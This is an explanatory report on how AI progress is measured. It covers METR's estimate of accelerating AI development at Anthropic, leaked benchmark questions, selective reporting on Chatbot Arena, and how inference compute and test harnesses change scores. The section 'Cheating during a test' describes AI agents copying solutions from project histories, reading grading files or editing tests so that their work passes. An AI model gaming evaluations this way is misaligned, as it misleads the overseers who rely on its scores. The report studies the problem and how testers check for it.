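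The figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also said that overfitting to the benchmarks or Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years could have inflated the 1.9 figure.

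More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

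Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redacted evidence may support a stronger conclusion than the AECI does, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

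Some headline figures left out the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and presents the slope of an index as a measure of how fast the company is developing AI.

### Whether an index can show acceleration

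A scale with an arbitrary zero and unit can arguably still show acceleration, because a claim of acceleration compares two slopes and doesn't depend on either choice. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of pace within two to three months when every model sped up.

The main statistical objection comes from the same simulations. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose a real acceleration occurs in 20 periods out of 100 and the method catches every one. At the average rate, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only two alarms in five would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence must then confirm. On the historical data, it found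 a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2. The false-alarm rates do not carry over directly to METR's method.

A more basic objection is that the scale itself may be uneven. Although the data are sparse, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the apparent speed-up. If each point above some level stood for half as much ability as a point below it, steady progress would look like a doubling of pace once models passed that level. But every company's models would then speed up at about the same score, and they seem not to have done so. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that OpenAI's trend on the ECI steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scores 2.16. Anthropic's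 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 2.22 in early 2025, months before Anthropic's trend changed.

Each company's pace of improvement roughly doubled once, but at different times. The industry's best score began rising faster in 2024, largely because OpenAI's did, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI after its own speed-up. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. That would be a real acceleration on the index, but a one-time change rather than the start of AI improving itself ever faster. METR disagrees about the cause, partly based on evidence that isn't public.

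A single jump can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds 6 more, that year's gain is 21 points, or 1.4 times the usual, even if the pace is the same before and after the jump. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was within about a point of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos with no other change could explain the results if only Anthropic's public models are counted, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them moved the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also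 matched the points well.

The evidence therefore supports a real speed-up on the tasks these indexes cover, but its size and cause are much less certain. The size matters because some forecasts magnify it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a doubling in the rate of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and computing power did not grow faster. If methods normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, and if they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast.

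Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, a two- to threefold gain in methods requires labour to speed up by the square of that gain, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

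The answer is very different if we start instead from METR's all-developer figure of 1.4. With the same two shares, methods would have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to speed up about 2.6 to 3.2 times before any adjustment for harder ideas. Such extrapolations also assume that gains on the ECI carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that task lengths projected from the ECI far exceed those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

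## Leaked questions, tuning to the test, selective reporting and cheating

An index that combines dozens of benchmarks still overstates ability if its component scores are too high. Scores can exceed ability for four reasons. The model may have seen the questions or answers during training (contamination). Its developer may have trained it for the benchmark's style of task. The developer may have tested many versions and published only the best result. Or the model may have cheated during the test, for example by finding the answers in a file it was not meant to read. A different check can reveal each problem.

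| Problem | Check | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Ask new questions of the same style and difficulty | The score drops |
| Tuning to the test | Use a different benchmark of the same skill | The gain on the original benchmark does not carry over |
| Selective reporting | Test the published version again on fresh data | The score falls back towards the average of all the versions |
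| Cheating | Read the record of the run, close the loophole and repeat the test | The score drops on the same questions |

### How researchers detect leaked questions

Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which can include published benchmark questions. They usually try to remove these questions by searching the text for matching strings of words.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, forum discussions and AI-generated text based on the questions can all remain in training data and still lead a model to the right answer.

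The most direct check is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and called the new set GSM1k. Its writers each saw three GSM8k examples and wrote problems of similar difficulty without help from AI. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and further checks.

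The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. When the researchers mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% they would get by guessing. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, but frontier models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text also tended to drop further (r² = 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Yet even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so its benchmark score exaggerated an ability that it did have.

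An easier check is to use questions that first appeared after a model's training data ends. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that one AI agent scored less than half as high on a collection of recent software bugs as on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 43.2%. Leaked answers may explain part of that gap, but the recent bugs may also be harder, because human reviewers had removed many faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Checking dates also can't rule out that a new question has an old answer. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) split questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow by date and concluded that models often succeeded mainly by recalling forum answers, some almost word for word.

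Overlap searches look for benchmark text in the training data, which most leading developers keep secret. *E2E-SWE* (2026) searched the models' output instead. It asked models to build programs that already existed as public projects, and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each model's code also appeared in the original. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks. Eight other models did not reach that level on any task, so standard code that every programmer uses is unlikely to explain the high overlap. This method misses answers that a model remembers but writes differently.

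Researchers can also show a model part of a question and ask for the rest from memory. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified problem and a few details from its description, but no access to the code. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of problems, and recalled specific parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%. This method misses material that a model has memorized but doesn't recall when prompted with that wording. A good guess can also look like a memory, since a model that knows a project well may guess which file contains a bug.

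### Paraphrased copies and narrow gains

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They used a computer search to find passages with similar meanings and an AI model to judge whether they matched. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the contest site CodeForces.

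None of the filters that developers use to remove leaked questions caught more than 6.5% of the equivalents. Together, the filters caught 10.87% of the equivalents for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and then tested it on the original questions from both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, even on the half left out of training. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, stayed at about 28%. In a more realistic experiment, each leaked question had four paraphrases per 10,000 training examples. The three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR that wasn't leaked than they did after training on clean data.

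Paraphrases can therefore teach a model a benchmark's style as well as particular answers. This weakens the GSM1k method, because a model that has learned the style will also do well on new questions written in that style. A different benchmark of the same skill is a better check, if the model can score well above chance on it. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, so that test might have missed a broader improvement.

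The effect also varied between tests. Training on paraphrases of MBPP raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, paraphrases barely helped, and one type lowered the score. All three models were much smaller than frontier models. Narrow gains may still be useful to people who need that kind of task done, but they mislead observers who mistake them for gains in general reasoning.

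### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for models to fix, in an attempt to repair an older benchmark. Three software experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

For its February 2026 review, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for one problem after being given a short excerpt from its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the repair from a problem's identifier alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

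OpenAI's audit of 138 difficult problems found two main kinds of fault. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three. The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

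Faulty tests also reward memory, because a model that remembers the original repair knows the unstated requirements that an equally skilled model would miss.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement at real software work. Its evidence shows that memorization helped models solve some problems, but not how much it contributed to the overall gain. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem. Outsiders therefore can't remove the faulty problems and recalculate the scores. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) also reports that project maintainers would reject many repairs that pass the tests.

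OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. But a commenter on the post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reported from a full audit that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

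OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken in a separate review. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Those figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Even if it solved every sound one, at least 14 points of its score came from broken tasks, by the engineers' count. Tests that accepted incomplete work were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, so they could account for at most about 9 of those points. The other 5 must come from tasks with excessively strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. The model may have remembered the repairs or correctly guessed what the tests required.

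No single public benchmark has taken over the role. OpenAI has called for new tests that experienced programmers write specifically for models. Companies also report results on private benchmarks, which are harder to leak but which outsiders can't check. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI did not disclose the benchmark's contents or any results for other companies' models.

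### Picking the best of many results

Chatbot Arena, whose operator now calls itself Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale in chess.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from 2 million of these contests and found that companies could test several versions of a model privately, then publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

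A company can get a higher rating through luck alone if it submits several identical copies of a model and reports only the highest rating. If each copy receives *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, and ties are ignored, its rating has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points. On average, the highest rating exceeds the true one by 0.56 standard errors for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

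| Identical copies | Average gain with 1,200 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 23 points | 14 points |

A 20-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only about 53%, but it can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

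Arena says in *Our response* that these two ratings were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a company that can choose between them still benefits from the error. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and adds that it fades as new votes arrive. If the best of 27 copies collected another 9,000 votes after its first 3,000, its undeserved lead would shrink to a quarter of its size, or about 3 points.

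The larger dispute is about versions that really differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent results from its simulation. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily and that this choice determines the result. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

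This is a fair defence if the company releases the version that won. Otherwise the public sees a rating for a model it can't use. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

Arena denies that it favoured large companies. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit private versions if capacity allows. It also promised that when a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until that model collected 2,000 fresh votes.

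### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the label, many people assumed it was the version they could download. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a post that lists the released version in 32nd place.

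Luck in the voting is unlikely to explain a 30-place difference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena wrote in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to suit human preferences. The high rating probably measured reasonably well how much voters liked the experimental version. It misled people because they applied it to a different model, and because voters' taste in chat is not the same as general ability.

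Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained otherwise similar models on different amounts of it and compared them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can be tuned to ArenaHard, but only indirect evidence that they can be tuned to the public leaderboard.

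### Cheating during a test

An AI agent that can open files and run programs may find a way to get credit for a task without doing it. The answer may be online, in a project's stored history or in a grading file the agent can open. The agent may also change the tests that check its work, or write a program that works only for the inputs those tests use. New questions don't prevent this, because the agent finds the answer or the loophole during the run rather than in its training data.

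Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes any project history from after the bug report. Such precautions can make a test less like real work, where human programmers often look things up, so a low score may understate what a model can do for a user.

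Testers also have to decide how to count runs in which they catch a model cheating. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by copying the answer. Its score is 60% if the tester counts the copied answers as passes, 45% if they count as failures, and 53% (45 of 85) if those tasks are left out. The model might have solved some of the 15 tasks without copying, so its ability on the full set could be anywhere from 45% to 60%. Rerunning those tasks with the loophole closed would narrow the range, unless the model found another way to cheat.

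### Whether inflated scores distort rankings or trends

Contamination may matter less for trends than for rankings, because a constant error doesn't change the size of a gain. If leaked questions inflate each year's best score by 8 points, a rise from 40% to 70% is still a real gain of 30 points. If the inflation instead grows from 2 points to 8 over that period, the real gain is 24 points.

The evidence from frontier models partly supports this view. GSM1k found little inflation in their scores. In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar check on Claude Mythos Preview with CharXiv, a benchmark about charts. Most of the benchmark's questions were in Anthropic's training data, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on the model's system card. Yet the model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on new variants, according to *Section 6* of the same notes. All the models scored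 slightly higher on the variants, so the variants may have been easier, which could have hidden a small benefit from memorization.

Anthropic also had a Claude model estimate how likely each SWE-bench repair was to have come from memory (described in the notes under *SWE-bench*). Mythos Preview kept its lead no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect repairs. This is useful evidence, but it depends on one Anthropic model correctly recognising what another has memorised.

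A change in score inflation distorts a small rise more than a large one. SWE-Bench Pro's best score rose 57 points in eight months. In the realistic experiment, the final gain on the untrained half of MuSR was roughly 11 points. If inflation on SWE-Bench Pro had grown from zero to 11 points in those eight months, it would account for about a fifth of the rise. Even 17 points, Olmo 3's final gain on the questions it had trained on in paraphrase, would account for less than a third. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only 6 points in six months, so a much smaller change in inflation could have produced most of that gain or hidden a larger one.

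Estimates of how much leaked problems inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on what counts as a leak. Suppose a model scores 80.9% and solves every leaked problem, but without its memory would solve leaked problems at the same rate as the others. If 18% of the problems leaked, its score without memory would be about 77%, or 4 points lower. If 65% leaked, it would be about 45%. The 45% figure is probably far too low, because a model can remember a few details of a problem without remembering its solution. Observers therefore can't work out how much a score is inflated from the number of leaked questions alone.

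Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of older programming benchmarks in which models performed 32% to 62.5% better on the questions most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Some of this gap may reflect easier questions rather than memorization, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have equivalents in the training data.

Rankings are more fragile than trends over time because rival models are often only a few points apart and contamination affects them unequally. In the E2E-SWE results, three Claude models reproduced large parts of existing programs from memory, while eight other models did not. If this raised their scores, the order of the models could change even though all of them were improving. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, where it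 may have memorised some material, but only one or two months ahead on many other benchmarks. Even if memorisation explains the whole difference, it accounts for only a month or two, which is enough to change which model leads but small compared with a year of progress.

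## Inference-time compute: how one model can have many scores

Even without leaks or cheating, a model's score depends on how much computation the tester lets it use to answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve scores for one model on one benchmark, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests for AI, changed only how much the model reasoned and which harness it ran in.

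### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute is to raise a model's reasoning effort, a setting with levels such as "low", "high" and "max". Tools also use more compute, because a model that runs a program or searches for a document has to read the result. A user can also run a team of agents, in which several copies of a model split up a job or check one another's work. The user pays for every copy and for the messages they exchange.

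Another option is to let the model try again. If it has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 20%. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. A company could truthfully report either 20% or 89% for the same model.

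The formula exaggerates the gain from repeated attempts when a model keeps failing on the same problems. A model that always solves the same 20 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 80 scores 20% whether it gets one attempt or ten. Most real cases fall between no gain and the gain the formula predicts.

The gain is also usable only if something can pick out the right answer. Someone who chooses one of the ten answers at random is right only 20% of the time. A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies a proof, would raise the success rate to the full 89%. If the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first accepted answer, the success rate is 69%. Even with unlimited attempts, it would reach only about 71%.

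Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer from several attempts. This helps when the right answer is also the model's most likely one. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a majority vote of eleven independent attempts is right 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its success rate to 25%.

Readers should therefore check how many attempts a score allows. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If attempts at each task are independent, the model's average score with one attempt per task could be from about 70% to 99.2%, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

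### Why scores often rise in a straight line

Researchers often plot scores against spending, with spending on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply it by the same factor. The points often fall close to a straight line, partly because problems vary widely in how much work they need.

A hypothetical test has five equal groups of problems. On each attempt, a model has a 100% chance of solving a problem in the first group, 10% in the second, and 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in the remaining three. Each attempt costs $1, and a perfect checker picks out any right answer.

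| Attempts per problem | Cost per problem | Score | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 22% | |
| 10 | $10 | 35% | 13 points |
| 100 | $100 | 55% | 20 points |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 75% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 93% | 18 points |

Each tenfold increase in spending lets the model solve roughly one more group of problems, so the score rises by a similar amount each time. On a logarithmic axis this looks like steady progress, but the last 18 points cost an extra $9,000 per problem. Longer reasoning can produce the same pattern if some problems need ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much reasoning as others.

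Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, describes how developers shifted from using more compute for training to using more compute for answers. Ord found that Claude Sonnet 3.7's scores on difficult mathematics problems rose in a straight line when plotted against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale. He pointed out that this means steady gains require exponentially more tokens. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that scores typically level off as a model reasons for longer.

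### The two scores of OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 set a record on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles that are new to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

The extra compute added 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. It roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Whether the gain was worth the money depends on the use, but it could matter a great deal to someone who needs reliable answers.

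Testing was expensive even before the 172-fold increase in compute. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that a separate run on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each, and scored 82.8%. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the larger run, which scored 91.5%. At the same price per unit of compute, the larger run would have cost about $1.1 million.

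Those prices were estimates, and by April 2025 ARC Prize had raised its figure for the cheaper configuration from $20 to $200 per puzzle (Ord, 2025). OpenAI also confirmed that the o3 it released that month was not the version ARC Prize had tested, so the 75.7% and 87.5% scores did not show how the o3 that customers could buy would perform. The first score was still good evidence of a major advance within a stated budget, and the second showed what was possible with far more money.

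### How a chart by release date hides spending

Most charts of AI progress plot each model's best score against its release date. If newer models also use more compute per answer, part of the slope comes from the extra compute. Suppose last year's model scored 40% with $1 of compute per task and this year's scores 70% with $100. If last year's model would have scored 60% with $100, only 10 of the 30 points come from improvements to the model.

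Ord (2025) tried to separate the benefits of better training and longer reasoning by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on. He attributed the gain at a similar number of tokens to better training, and the rest to longer reasoning. Longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the improvement on the three benchmarks he reports.

These shares don't mean that the older model could have made most of the gains with a bigger budget, since it might have rambled if told to write ten times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that new training pays off largely by making longer outputs useful, but adds that training also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before at any budget. Learning to use a long chain of reasoning is a real advance, though users pay for that reasoning each time.

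Some progress doesn't depend on unlimited spending. ARC Prize also runs competitions on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, where entries must run under strict compute limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the test o3 took, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Competitors could have specialised in this type of puzzle, so the rise is weaker evidence of general ability, but they couldn't have achieved it by spending ever more to run their entries.

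### Ord's argument about the cost of agents

A developer pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for inference each time the model does a task. If progress depends increasingly on inference, a new record may show what AI can do at any price long before most people can afford that performance. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effects of this shift depend on whether developers use the extra inference mainly to serve customers or to train new models. Customers would not pay again with every task for inference used in training.

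Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applies the argument to METR's time horizons. He divides the cost of doing a task by the time it would take a skilled human, to get an hourly rate he can compare with a wage. If tasks become three times longer each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly rate stays the same. If the cost grows faster, AI becomes less competitive with human workers even as its time horizon rises.

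Ord estimated hourly rates from a METR chart that plots time horizon against cost. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour at best. At their most economical, AI agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Near the limits of what the models could do, the rates rose to $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost rose nearly 25 times, from about $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long. An agent also fails half of the tasks at its 50% time horizon.

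Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he lists several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and METR seems to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of an older one, o1. The true costs of those models could be several times lower.

The method may also exaggerate the hourly cost. A model's time horizon depends on its results on tasks of many lengths, so a bigger budget can raise the horizon by adding a few successes on very long tasks. Suppose a budget of $40 per task lets a model finish some four-hour tasks, raising its horizon to two hours. Dividing the $40 budget by the two-hour horizon gives $20 an hour, even if a two-hour task typically costs only $3 when the model succeeds.

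METR's data allow a more direct estimate, based on the tokens that models used when they succeeded at tasks near their time horizons. By this estimate, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and that share has not risen from one generation to the next. Models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks, so 3% is probably too low for typical work. But if the share isn't rising, models cost more per task mainly because the tasks are longer, which also makes them more expensive for humans to do.

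Epoch AI replies to Ord that even a high initial cost soon falls. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

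If an AI agent costs ten times too much when it first succeeds at a job, it would become affordable in about 12 to 17 months, based on Epoch AI's range. The wait could be longer for real work. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between a record and its widespread use, but the evidence that the delay will keep growing is much weaker.

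### When settings hide what a model can do

A test can also understate ability if the tester uses a low-compute setting or a poor harness. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, gives a model simple computer games without explaining the rules or the goal. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The Decoder reported at launch that every frontier model scored below 1%.

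In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and a few brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too.

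OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The model could now keep its reasoning, and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used only about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September support its main point. The table gives the score and total cost of each run, with costs rounded to the nearest $100. "Provider adapter" is ARC Prize's name for a harness that preserves reasoning and uses compaction.

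| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

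On the standard harness, a tester who chose low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could reach 62.7%. With the adapter, effort hardly affected the score. Maximum effort cost the least on both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. In March, models had scored below 1%, which showed that frontier models could barely play these games through a minimal interface, but not how the same models would do with better memory. Still, the harness probably wasn't the main problem for the earlier models, because GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and tripling that would give only 1.2%.

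The 70.3% is the better figure for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. The order of these three models changes if we compare their best scores. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra has 100%, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and Argon has 97.46%. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Argon shrinks from 31.4 points to 0.26.

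People can solve every game, but not necessarily every game each. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so the model's 70.3% doesn't mean it is 30 points short of a typical person. ARC Prize bases its human baseline for each level only on the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. Similarly, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that people solved 100% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the sense that at least two testers solved each one, out of between two and ten who tried. This 100% is closer to a model's score over several attempts than to its score on one.

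The 100% score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn these games and play them efficiently when it can use the memory features OpenAI designed for it. That score is probably the better guide to what customers get, since OpenAI uses such features in its products. But it doesn't show that the model can learn any task as well as a person. After GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score, ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model had reached human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

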